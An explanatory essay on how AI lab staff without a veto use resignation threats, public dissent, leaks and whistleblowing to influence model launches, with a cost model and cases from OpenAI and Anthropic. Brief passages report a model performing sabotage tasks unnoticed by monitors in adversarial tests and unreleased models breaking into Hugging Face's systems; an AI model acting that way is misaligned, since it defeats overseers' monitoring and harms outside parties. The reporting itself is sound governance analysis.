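# Resignation threats, public dissent and leaks as informal leverage over AI launch decisions

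## What staff without a veto can do about a launch

Informal leverage over AI launches is the ability of a company's staff to change what it releases, or when, without the formal power to stop a release. The staff concerned are mainly researchers who test new models for dangerous abilities at companies that build the most capable systems (frontier models), such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These researchers advise executives, who decide whether to release, delay, restrict or shelve a model or feature and may go against the advice.

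Staff who lose that argument can still act. They can threaten to resign, by stating or hinting that they will leave if the launch goes ahead. They can dissent publicly, by criticising the company under their own names. They can leak internal information to a journalist or another outsider without permission. Or they can make a whistleblower disclosure, a report of wrongdoing or danger that the law may protect if it is made to the right recipient in the right form. How much any of these actions can achieve depends first on who has authority over the launch.

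### From testing to release

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's policy for models that could cause severe harm, defined as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold also needs them during development.

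Technical staff first run automated tests on every model that might cross a threshold and write up the results in a Capabilities Report. If a model needs safeguards, a Safeguards Report describes them and the remaining risk. Staff have real influence because they design the tests and judge how far to trust them, but they don't decide whether to release the model. There was a dispute in 2026 over who does this work at OpenAI. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a Financial Times report that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team in July, but OpenAI denied this and said the team remained.

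Both reports go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. Executives appoint its members and chair for one-year terms. In April 2025 the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. The group cannot hold up a launch. Executives may decide without it, and OpenAI states in the framework that the group cannot "filibuster".

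OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision on whether to launch and accepts any remaining risk. The board's Safety and Security Committee sits above the executives. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that this committee would become an independent oversight body with authority to delay launches, as Peters reported in *Openai independent safety board stop model releases*. Under the 2025 framework, the committee can review decisions and demand reports, and the board may reverse a decision. That amounts to a formal veto, a written right to stop a launch even if the chief executive disagrees. The directors who hold it depend heavily on what the company tells them. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, point out that directors, senior managers and employees on other projects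 can all find it hard to tell whether a company is following its own framework.

The public sees a version of the safety findings only at the end. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), released with its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, reported that Astra's written reasoning gave monitors less information than its predecessor's, and that the model could sometimes carry out sabotage tasks unnoticed in adversarial tests. Executives who overrule a warning therefore have to consider that it may be published, although the framework allows them to redact or summarise it.

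OpenAI revised parts of this procedure during 2026. In August it announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September it was still applying the framework's thresholds, rating Astra Critical for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to meet Californian and European law, relies on an appendix to the 2025 rules for details of who decides on deployment. By November a model needed a safety review before it could move from research to internal use, and another before release, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The added reviews give safety staff more occasions to object. OpenAI writes that its conclusions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the board committee, which leaves open how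 often either happens.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, the company publishes a Risk Report on all its public models every three to six months, and adds a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. Internal experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision on the risk assessment and any release plans. They send their decision, with the internal criticism, to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees outside the management. A Risk Report needs the approval of the board and the Trust only if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's models add relatively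 little to the risks other developers already impose.

The Responsible Scaling Officer is the staff member closest to having a veto, because the officer's duties include approving deployment decisions, but the policy's sections on procedure and governance contain no rule for when the officer refuses and the chief executive insists.

Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. A rewrite in February 2026 replaced that promise with narrower ones, including one to delay for as long as Anthropic holds a significant lead in highly capable AI. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request outside review of Risk Reports and to approve the choice of reviewers (Anthropic, 2026). For staff without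 a veto, the loss of the general promise to pause probably matters more, because executives can more easily dismiss a complaint about how they used their discretion than one about the breach of a plain commitment.

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria and found that most left it unclear who had the final decision or a right of veto. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, while Anthropic scored 75% on the version of its policy then in force. These scores cover written commitments, and practice may be better or worse.

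### What counts as leverage

Since executives can overrule their advisers, staff who want a different outcome have to change what executives want to do. Informal leverage is the ability to change a launch decision, without a formal veto, by making one option worse for the people who decide. The measure of its use on a given occasion is its counterfactual effect, the difference between what the company did and what it would have done without the pressure.

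A little notation helps to keep leverage apart from its neighbours. Let *B* be what executives expect to gain by launching now instead of waiting, and *H* the harm they expect from launching now, in the same units. Let *p* be the probability, in their eyes, that staff will react to the launch with a resignation, a leak or something similar, and *L* what that reaction would cost the company or the executives themselves. They launch now if

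*B* > *H* + *pL*.

Persuading executives with evidence raises *H*. Leverage raises *pL* instead, so it can delay a launch that executives believe is safe. Mere protest, such as an angry message that nobody in charge expects to have consequences, changes neither term. A formal veto takes the choice away from the executives, however large *B* is. For example, if *B* is 10 and *H* is 6, the company would launch without leverage. If executives see a one-in-four chance of a leak that would cause them a loss of 20, *H* + *pL* rises to 11 and they wait. A test result that raised *H* to 11 would also make them wait, without any threat of a leak.

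The two influences overlap in real cases. An executive may take a researcher's willingness to give up her job as a sign that the danger is real, in which case her threat raises *H* as well as *pL*. Likewise, someone might leak an alarming test result. Separating the two influences requires knowing why executives acted, and outsiders seldom know that. Three invented cases show how the definition works.

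A researcher might tell her manager that she will quit if a model ships on Monday. If the servers then fail on Sunday and delay the launch by two weeks, her threat has no counterfactual effect, because the launch would have slipped anyway. A newspaper that learned of both events could easily report that the company backed down. The researcher may still have had leverage, since the executives might have delayed the launch for her if the servers had kept working. The counterfactual test measures what pressure did on one occasion, so it can miss leverage that an accident left unused.

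At a second company, nobody has threatened anything. The executives read a worrying test result, remember an earlier leak, and delay the launch for a month so that the engineers can fix the problem before a journalist hears of it. Without the prospect of a leak, they would have gone ahead. Staff have changed the decision without acting, and perhaps without knowing it. People with power adjust their conduct to what they expect others to do, which the political scientist Carl Friedrich called the rule of anticipated reactions. Homewood and colleagues cite a loosely similar finding from research on auditing, that employees tend to perform better when they anticipate an audit, although in that case it is the staff who adjust.

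Such a delay leaves behind no resignation letter or article, and the company can truthfully announce that it wanted more time for testing. A list of known cases therefore undercounts leverage. It is also likely to overrepresent failures, because staff whose private threat works have no need to go public, while many public resignations follow arguments that staff have already lost. The list can also credit staff with delays they did not cause, as the failed servers show. But the absence of a record is not evidence of hidden influence, because from outside, a postponement out of fear of a leak looks exactly like one out of ordinary caution. Telling them apart requires meeting minutes, messages or testimony from people who were in the room.

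Suppose a researcher shows the chief executive a test result, and the chief executive, convinced that the model is dangerous, calls off the launch. The researcher has changed the decision, perhaps more completely than any threat could have, but this is persuasion and falls outside the definition. Something close to this happened at OpenAI in August 2026. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that evaluations from the preceding few days, together with expert assessments, led the company to conclude that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra. It paused some of its work. The finding carried extra force because OpenAI's own framework requires the company to halt further development when a model is at the Critical level, until it has specified adequate safeguards.

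Even this example is less clear-cut than the invented one. In July, unreleased OpenAI models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI was under close scrutiny. According to Axios, OpenAI told reporters that its new safety measures were not simply a reaction to the breach. The evidence may well have been decisive, but a company under that scrutiny would also have had reason to consider how a launch would look if the results came out later.

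### Leaving and complaining

The economist Albert Hirschman supplied the standard vocabulary for these choices in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse, the people who belong to it or buy from it can leave, which he called exit, or try to change it by complaining, which he called voice. When people leave, managers learn that something is wrong but not what it is. People who complain can explain the problem, but complaining takes effort and managers may ignore it. He called the attachment that keeps people from leaving at once loyalty, and it gives complaints time to work.

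Managers can disregard a critic who has nowhere else to go, but they have more reason to listen to one who might leave and whom they would miss. Hirschman also saw that complaints can weaken when leaving is easy. His best-known example was the Nigerian railways, which kept performing badly even though shippers could send their goods by lorry. The customers who would have complained most effectively switched to lorries, and their departure hurt the managers very little because the state covered the railway's losses.

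A job offer from a rival makes a safety researcher's threat to resign more believable, but it also makes leaving without first objecting more attractive. Obsolete notes that John Schulman, who led alignment work at OpenAI, left in 2024 for Anthropic, which former OpenAI safety staff had started. A departure like that need not be a protest. But if the most worried people keep leaving, those who remain will on average be less inclined to object to the next launch, and the company will hear fewer complaints whether or not its launches are safer.

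Staff who stay and object can also lose influence as their dissent becomes routine. Hirschman discussed officials who doubted the Vietnam War but remained in the Johnson administration. Their colleagues came to treat them as the resident dissenters, listened politely, and discounted objections they could predict. A standing safety review runs a similar risk if executives start to treat its warnings as one more item on the launch checklist.

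Hirschman also observed that people can't always escape a harm by leaving. A customer can avoid a bad product by buying another, but an employee who believes a model endangers the public is no safer after leaving the company that built it. Such employees have a motive to keep criticising the company after they resign, as Jan Leike did when he left OpenAI in 2024.

Whether staff object to a launch inside the company depends on what they know and how safe they feel speaking up. OpenAI employees may request a summary of test results and of the advisory group's recommendation, subject to limits for highly sensitive information. Anthropic commits to sharing the full text of its Risk Reports with at least 200 employees, accepting anonymous reports of breaches of its policy, and protecting those who make them from retaliation. Employees who have seen a finding may still keep quiet after watching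 what happened to colleagues. The Associated Press reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that three safety researchers raised this fear when OpenAI dismissed them in October 2026. The company said they had mishandled sensitive information, while one of the researchers said they were dismissed for putting safety first.

In Hirschman's terms, a resignation threat is voice backed by the possibility of exit. It gives a researcher leverage because the company can still act to keep her. Once she has left, postponing the launch will not bring her back unless she offers to return. She can still speak out or take colleagues with her.

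Public dissent is voice that reaches customers, recruits and legislators as well as executives, and most of the harm to the company comes from how these outsiders react. Staff who speak out while employed there use voice alone and can still be punished by their employer, while those who speak out as they leave combine voice with exit.

Staff who leak are objecting without resigning, and usually without giving their names. Anonymity protects them, but it also prevents bargaining, since executives cannot make concessions to somebody they cannot identify. Before publication, a leak therefore influences a launch mainly because executives anticipate it, as with the executives who delayed although nobody had spoken.

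Some companies have begun to give staff an authorised way to talk to outsiders. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, one of which, Apollo Research, is to place a team of six inside the company for four months. OpenAI keeps some control over what the public hears. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo may say that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Homewood and colleagues note that employees sometimes tell reviewers about problems they have not shared with senior management, and they list self-censorship among the risks of such reviews.

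A whistleblower disclosure takes an employee's concern to a recipient that may have legal power over the company. The disclosure cannot itself stop a launch, so it is still informal leverage even where a regulator could later impose a penalty. California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own published framework, although Stelling and colleagues caution that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. If a company's promises are vague, an employee will find it harder to show that a launch has broken them.

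## When a threat to resign carries weight

A researcher's threat to resign over a launch will probably fail unless four conditions hold: the company needs her and whoever would go with her, they would really leave, losing them would hurt the company more than a delay, and executives hear of the threat while they can still change their plans.

Two inequalities make the argument more precise. One describes the company's choice. Suppose *n* people threaten to leave. Executives put the chance that each of them would go at *p* and the loss from each departure at *L*, so the loss they expect from launching is *p* × *n* × *L*. Waiting costs them *D*, which is what they expect to gain by launching now minus the harm they expect from it (*B* − *H* in the earlier notation). They delay if

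*p* × *n* × *L* > *D*.

Only departures that a delay would prevent belong in *p*. Somebody who has already accepted another job gives the executives no reason to wait. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a threat works only if it comes with an assurance that whoever gives way will be spared. A researcher who wants a delay therefore has to convince the executives that she would stay if she got it.

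The other inequality describes the choice facing each person who threatens. Let *S* be what staying is worth to her once the company has launched regardless, and *E* what leaving is worth. Her threat is credible if

*S* < *E*.

Pay, interesting work and unvested shares (shares she forfeits if she leaves before a set date) all raise *S*. Distaste for working on something she thinks is dangerous and embarrassment at having backed down both lower *S*. Executives can see her pay but not her distaste, so they can only estimate the probability, *p*, that *S* is below *E*. They may therefore dismiss a sincere threat as a bluff, or give in to a bluff because they believe it.

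### An invented example

Suppose, using invented figures, that a delay would cost an AI company $200 million, each departure would cost it $20 million, and executives see a 30% chance that any given person who threatens to leave will do so. Each threat then represents an expected loss of $6 million. If ten people threaten to leave, the expected loss is $60 million, less than the cost of delay, so the company launches. Even if executives were certain that all ten would leave, the loss would only equal the cost of delay, and the threat would still fail. At a 30% chance, at least 34 people would have to threaten to leave for the expected loss to exceed the cost of delay.

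The threshold moves a long way when the assumptions change:

| Invented case | At stake per person | Cost of delay | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $6 million | $200 million | 34 |
| A joint pledge or a waiting job doubles *p* to 0.6 | $12 million | $200 million | 17 |
| Unvested shares cut *p* to 0.1 | $2 million | $200 million | 101 |
| Staff are harder to replace (*L* = $60 million) | $18 million | $200 million | 12 |
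| The delay is half as costly | $6 million | $100 million | 17 |

Real companies don't publish these quantities, and executives may never write them down. The example is useful mainly for showing what a small team would have to change to win.

### How replaceable the staff are

*AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a November 2026 blog post on Astral Codex Ten, argues that skilled AI researchers are so scarce that if a dozen of the best threatened to walk out, their company would want to negotiate regardless of what the law required. It values a good researcher at tens of millions of dollars. This roughly matches the table's fourth case, in which twelve people are enough even though executives think most of them are bluffing. Lovely's *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak* also calls researchers irreplaceable and points to pay packages of a billion dollars.

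These arguments apply much better to staff who make models more capable than to staff who test them for danger. OpenAI lost many of its safety staff in 2024 and kept releasing models. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher there, estimated that about 16 of some 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that can do anything a person can) remained, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He told Fortune (2024) that the company was increasingly marginalising people who did this work. Some prominent scientists, including Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, thought the safety concerns were overblown, and an executive who agreed with them would put *L* for safety staff close to zero.

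OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 suggests the same thing. The company told the Associated Press that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Even if that is true, it judged that it could manage without them.

A resignation can hurt a company beyond the loss of that person's work. OpenAI's framework calls for test results before a release, so losing the people who produce them could slow later launches. Resignations can also change how colleagues see the company. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, argues that AI companies are afraid their staff will decide they are working for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. He advocates more pressure on the companies, but the mechanism is plausible, and the basic inequality leaves out recruitment. If the executives in the example also expected the dispute to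 put off recruits worth $50 million to them, the threshold would fall from 34 people to 26.

I think this reply is too strong for a lone tester, whom a large company can usually replace, but about right for a whole team. So I expect a group's size and cohesion to matter more than any one member's seniority. A group's leverage may shrink over time. Lovely and Astral Codex Ten both predict that researchers will lose bargaining power as AI systems learn to do AI research, and the blog post warns that this could begin as soon as 2027.

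### Whether they would really go

Staff have strong reasons to stay, and a company can add to them. In 2017 the founders of DeepMind, an AI laboratory that Google had bought three years earlier, tried to break away from Google. Google raised the pay and share awards of the founders and their staff, and they stayed, as Lovely recounts from reporting by The New York Times. So a company has options besides delaying a launch or losing people. If it can keep the staff who object for less than *D*, it will pay them and launch on time. It could also offer them a larger budget or a few more tests.

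A hypothetical researcher illustrates the personal inequality. She would earn $8 million by staying two more years, including $5 million in unvested shares. She would give up $3 million to avoid being part of the launch, so staying is worth a net $5 million to her. Her best job offer elsewhere is worth $4 million, so she stays, and executives who guess that she will can ignore her threat to resign.

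An employee who values staying at $5 million will leave if a rival company offers her a job worth $6 million. If she has promised her colleagues that she will resign, and breaking that promise would feel as bad as losing $2 million, staying is worth only $3 million to her and she will leave even for a $4 million job. Once her shares have vested, she keeps them whether she stays or not, so her threat to resign is much more believable until the company grants her new ones.

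Some people do give up a lot of money when they leave. Kokotajlo gave up equity so that he could criticise OpenAI, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity had vested. These sacrifices could not win concessions for the people who made them, but they gave executives a reason to take the next threat to resign more seriously.

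In a joint pledge, each person promises to leave if the company launches, provided that enough colleagues promise the same. Nobody has to go first or alone, and the organisers can keep names secret until enough people have signed. A pledge also makes people more likely to leave together, which matters if losing a whole team at once is worse for the company than losing its members one at a time.

Suppose that 20 testers threaten to leave, on the starting figures, and that losing all of them would cost the company an extra $300 million by halting its next launch. If each decides independently, the chance that all 20 leave is less than one in ten billion, so executives can ignore the extra loss. The remaining expected loss of $120 million is too small to make them delay the launch. If the testers have committed to act together, and executives think there is a 30% chance that they will all leave,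 the extra loss adds $90 million to the expected loss. The total of $210 million is enough to justify a delay, even though no tester is more likely to leave than before.

A pledge to leave is much harder to obtain than a signature. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 that urged Washington to back an international system for slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Signing it committed nobody to resign. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026) reported that some AI workers joked that they had lost count of the open letters they had signed. Executives can reasonably assign a low *p* to a signature that requires so little of the signer.

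### What a delay costs

Competition is the main reason to doubt that delaying a launch harms a company less than losing staff. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong, inexpensive model in January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he would bring some releases forward (Nolan, 2025, *Another OpenAI researcher quits*). Steven Adler, a safety researcher who had left OpenAI, complained that same month that even a responsible company faces rivals who can cut corners to catch up. If a rival would release an equally dangerous model anyway, a company that delays loses customers and does little to protect the public.

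Companies still accept some delays. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that OpenAI paused part of its work on Astra in August 2026 and that Anthropic postponed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security. These decisions suggest that *D* is sometimes bearable, but they are not evidence that a resignation threat caused either delay. A threat is also more likely to succeed when the demand is for two more weeks of testing than when it is for the company to abandon a model.

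Staff at rival companies could lower *D* by acting together. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical case in which OpenAI's management orders researchers to build a type of model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, arguing that Anthropic will otherwise build it first. If employees at both companies refused, neither company would have to fear the other. Executives have more difficulty making such a deal because they worry about antitrust law, as The Irish Times reported. The blog post notes that a deal between employees might also be borderline legal, and that Meta or DeepSeek could still build such a model.

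A company preparing to list on the stock market has more to lose from a late product, but also from a public walkout that investors might take as a warning. Which risk is larger probably depends on whether the staff could convince investors. Anthropic filed confidentially for a listing in June 2026 and was reportedly aiming for mid-October, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that different approaches to safety could put Anthropic and OpenAI on different release schedules just as both prepared to list.

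Some employees might leave because of a delay. Engineers who have worked for months towards a release may prefer a company that ships its products, and executives have to count them as well. If *m* such people would each leave with probability *q*, at a loss of *L* each, the condition becomes

*p* × *n* × *L* > *D* + *q* × *m* × *L*.

If there are 20 impatient engineers and *q* is 0.1, the right-hand side of the invented example rises to $240 million, so the safety staff need 41 people instead of 34.

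### Reaching executives in time

Many employees leave without giving the company anything to bargain over. Kokotajlo described the people who left OpenAI in 2024 as "individually giving up", without coordination. Coxon told The New York Times, in an interview that The Irish Times republished, that his decision built up gradually until something snapped. An employee who reaches that point may resign without ever having named a condition for staying. Employees who do name a condition may still learn of a worrying test result only days before a launch, when the company has already briefed customers and a delay costs more.

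Staff can get round this by telling whoever makes the launch decision early, and saying exactly what would persuade them to stay. Astral Codex Ten suggests that people thinking of quitting first take advice from Psst, a non-profit that offers legal help to technology workers, because threatening to quit may get them what they want. However, speaking early gives the company time to look for replacements, or to move the person to work that matters less to the launch.

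Future launches also matter because the same people may argue again over the next model. Executives who give way once may expect more threats, so they have a reason to refuse even when this delay would do little harm. Staff who threaten to resign and then stay will be less credible next time, and those who leave cannot threaten again. The single-launch inequality therefore probably overstates how readily a company would yield to a small group, though it could understate this where executives expect to need the same testers for every future release.

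### The OpenAI staff letter of November 2023

The clearest successful mass threat to resign at an AI company was over the dismissal of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, not a launch. The board dismissed him on Friday 17 November 2023 over concerns about his candour. Late that Sunday, OpenAI named Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive, and Altman was set to join Microsoft, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Microsoft hired the ex CEO of OpenAI*.

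On Monday, employees published a letter to the board threatening to follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors resigned and the company brought back both him and its former president, Greg Brockman. They wrote that they could not work for people who "lack competence, judgment and care for our mission and employees", as quoted by Vance, Ludlow and Savov in *OpenAI staff threaten to quit in favor of Microsoft*. The signatories said only that they might resign, according to Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, so the threat was less absolute than many headlines suggested.

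The number of signatures grew quickly, from nearly 500 in Neowin's count to about 600 in Vance and colleagues' and more than 700 in South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless board quits*. By the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, both signed. So did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had removed Altman. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, reported that he deeply regretted his part in the removal.

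Microsoft made the threat much easier to believe. According to SBS's *OpenAI is in crisis*, the signatories wrote that the company had assured them that a new subsidiary had jobs for every OpenAI employee, so they could expect to keep working with the same colleagues under the same leader. One researcher warned on social media that without Altman and Brockman there would be "no OpenAI left to govern", The Guardian reported.

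Investors wanted Altman back too, and Microsoft, the largest of them, signalled that it would not object. The remaining directors at first resisted both groups. Altman returned five days after his dismissal, and OpenAI remade its board (*OpenAI insiders warn of ‘reckless’ race for dominance*, Honolulu Star-Advertiser, 2024). He regained his board seat only in March 2024, after an investigation found that his conduct did not require his removal.

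The letter fits the inequality well. With 747 people, even a *p* of 0.1 would have meant about 75 departures, and Microsoft's offer made a much higher *p* reasonable. But the employees never had to carry out their threat, so nobody knows how many would have left. The letter's effect also cannot be separated from that of the investors, who were pressing for the same result and might have obtained it on their own.

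A safety team could copy some of what the signatories did. They acted at the same time, had somewhere to go, and made a demand the board could meet within days. A rival that offered to hire a whole testing team would raise *p* for its members, much as Microsoft's offer did for the signatories. Anthropic has already hired individual researchers from OpenAI, including Jan Leike, who had co-led its long-term safety team.

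The team could not match the numbers or the allies that OpenAI's staff had in 2023. Thirty people made up about 4% of the staff then. In February, Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) cited an estimate of fewer than 10,000 employees, and thirty people would be 0.3% of a workforce of 10,000. Senior managers and investors also sided with the staff in 2023. In a dispute over a launch, the managers would usually be the people under pressure, and investors would often prefer the earlier release. Several employees known for their concern about safety, including Leike and Kokotajlo, appear not to have signed the letter, according to Transformer, although Leike did call on the board to resign. The episode is good evidence that a company cannot survive losing nearly everyone, but weak evidence about what it would do to keep thirty people.

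### Threats over a single release

There appears to be no publicly documented case of a person or team at an AI company threatening to resign unless the company delayed or dropped a particular release. A court filing or a little-noticed interview could still describe one.

Neither of the closest cases is clearly a threat to resign over a particular release. Zoë Hitzig, a researcher, resigned from OpenAI in February 2026 over its advertising plans, but she is not known to have offered to stay if the company changed them. The same week, CNN (2026) relayed a report that OpenAI had fired Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she denied, and that her dismissal was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She had objected to a specific feature, but the report did not mention a threat to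 resign.

Staff pressure in late 2026 was broader. After Coxon resigned, AI workers urged executives to pause development, according to The Irish Times. In November, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI warned that unreleased models were too dangerous to release, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous*. Neither account describes anyone threatening to resign if a model was launched.

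Such threats may be rare, but there are also good reasons why outsiders would not hear of them. Executives who give in have reason to keep quiet, because publicity would encourage other staff to make similar threats. The employee also has reason to keep quiet, since a company can change its plans more easily if nobody calls the change a surrender. An employee who threatens to resign and then stays may be embarrassed to talk about it, and one who leaves may have signed an agreement that restricts criticism, as OpenAI asked departing staff to do until 2024.

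Many threats are probably also too vague to record. A researcher might tell her manager that she is not sure she could stay after a launch, without naming a deadline or making a demand. The manager may still understand what she means, but the two could later disagree in good faith about whether she had threatened to resign.

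## Public criticism by departing and serving staff

A threat to resign can only work before the company has decided. Most public criticism of AI companies comes later, from people who have already left, so the company can no longer keep them by changing its plans. The criticism's effect on the next launch therefore depends on how other people react.

### How criticism could reach a launch decision

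Public criticism probably puts pressure on a company most directly through recruiting because, as Wiblin argued, a company with a bad reputation finds it harder to hire and keep researchers. Colleagues may also follow the critic out. Rosie Campbell, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, told colleagues in late 2024 that she was leaving because she thought she could do more from outside, now that a senior adviser had left and the company had closed his team.

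Customers can switch to a rival's model, although most probably care more about how well a model works than about disputes among its makers. Legislators can do more, but slowly. In August 2024 two former OpenAI employees, Daniel Kokotajlo and William Saunders, wrote to Scott Wiener, the state senator behind a Californian bill on powerful AI models, that OpenAI's complaints about the bill "do not seem in good faith", as Goldman reported in *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024). The legislature passed the bill, but the governor vetoed it in September. Even if he had signed it, it would have come too late for any model that was nearly ready.

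Press coverage carries criticism to all these audiences and to executives. In 2025, Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI engineer, recalled a friend's joke that the company ran on "twitter vibes".

Bad publicity delays a launch only if launching now would bring more of it than waiting. In the earlier example, executives expect a gain of 10 and a harm of 6 from launching now. Suppose a tester writes publicly that this model failed its safety tests, and executives expect the scandal to add 5 to the harm if they release the model now and nothing if they fix it first. The harm from launching now would then total 11, which is more than the gain, so they wait. If she instead writes that the whole company is reckless, and recruits and customers react the same way whatever happens to this model, the company loses 5 whether it launches now or waits. Executives then have no more reason to wait than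 before.

Criticism of a company's direction can still matter for later launches. A company that people already think is reckless may be hurt more by the next accident, and it may try to repair its reputation by setting up a committee or inviting outside checks. But executives can take these steps without changing a release date. Critics also have a practical reason to keep their criticism general, since explaining what is wrong with a particular model usually means revealing confidential test results.

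### Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI

Jan Leike was OpenAI's head of alignment, the work of making AI systems follow human goals. He and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, led the Superalignment team, which looked for ways to control AI systems more capable than all humans combined. When OpenAI announced the team in the summer of 2023, it promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company then had. The team needed computing power to train and test models, so its share largely determined what it could do. OpenAI apparently did not keep this promise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's former AI alignment head slams company's lack of safety priorities*.

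OpenAI presented GPT-4o, a model that could hold a spoken conversation, on Monday 13 May 2024. On Tuesday Sutskever announced he was leaving, and Leike followed within hours. On Friday Leike explained in a series of posts on X that he had disagreed with the company's leaders about its priorities "for quite some time", and that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products" (Goldman and Kahn, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*, 2024). His team had been "sailing against the wind" and had at times fought for computing power, according to The Decoder.

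Leike did not name GPT-4o, although the timing made it easy to read "shiny products" as a reference to it. The dispute he described had begun long before that week. Journalists later reported that OpenAI had rushed the model's safety tests, a charge he did not make in his posts. OpenAI had already presented GPT-4o when he spoke, so he could not have delayed its announcement. The launch may have brought his criticism more coverage, since reporters were already writing about OpenAI.

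Altman replied that Leike was right and that OpenAI had a lot more to do. A day later he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, defended the company's record at greater length and wrote that its safety work would have to keep improving as models became more capable. Leike had asked for more resources for the Superalignment team's safety research, but OpenAI had meanwhile dissolved the team and was moving its work into other research groups, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Goldman and Kahn.

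On 28 May OpenAI announced a board committee on safety and security. The same day Leike said that he was joining Anthropic to continue his research. If his criticism affected later launches, it most likely did so through the committee, because OpenAI said four months later that the committee would have the authority to delay releases. OpenAI was also under pressure from other sources. Fortune (2024) described a series of scandals that had damaged the company's image, and in May the actress Scarlett Johansson accused it of imitating her voice. *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (Salib, 2024) brought the dispute to lawyers and policy specialists within a week. Any of these could have persuaded the board that it needed to show more oversight.

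### The other departures of 2024

By Kokotajlo's count, nearly half of OpenAI's long-term safety staff had left by August 2024. Besides Leike and Sutskever, they included co-founder John Schulman and the researchers Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and Jonathan Uesato, according to Goldman.

Kokotajlo suspected that many of them shared his view that OpenAI was close to building AGI and unready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them. He also described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on AGI's dangers, and said the company's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what they could publish. OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and agreed that rigorous debate about AI's risks was crucial.

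Miles Brundage, the senior adviser whose departure influenced Campbell, resigned in October after more than six years, and OpenAI disbanded his team, which had studied how ready the company and the world were for AGI. Steven Adler, whose work had included leading safety for product launches, left at the end of the year. When he announced his departure in January 2025, he criticised the race to build AGI rather than particular releases, calling it "a very risky gamble, with huge downside" (Fortune, 2025).

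Because these people left one at a time, executives never had to weigh losing the whole group against a single delay. The exits probably hurt OpenAI's reputation and its capacity for safety research more than its release schedule.

### Four resignations in 2026

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research, announced his departure in a letter that gave executives almost no indication of which launch to change, or how. The two-page letter, which he posted in February with footnotes, warned that "the world is in peril", according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). He did not explain exactly why he was leaving, but Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* quotes him as writing that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let "our values govern our actions".

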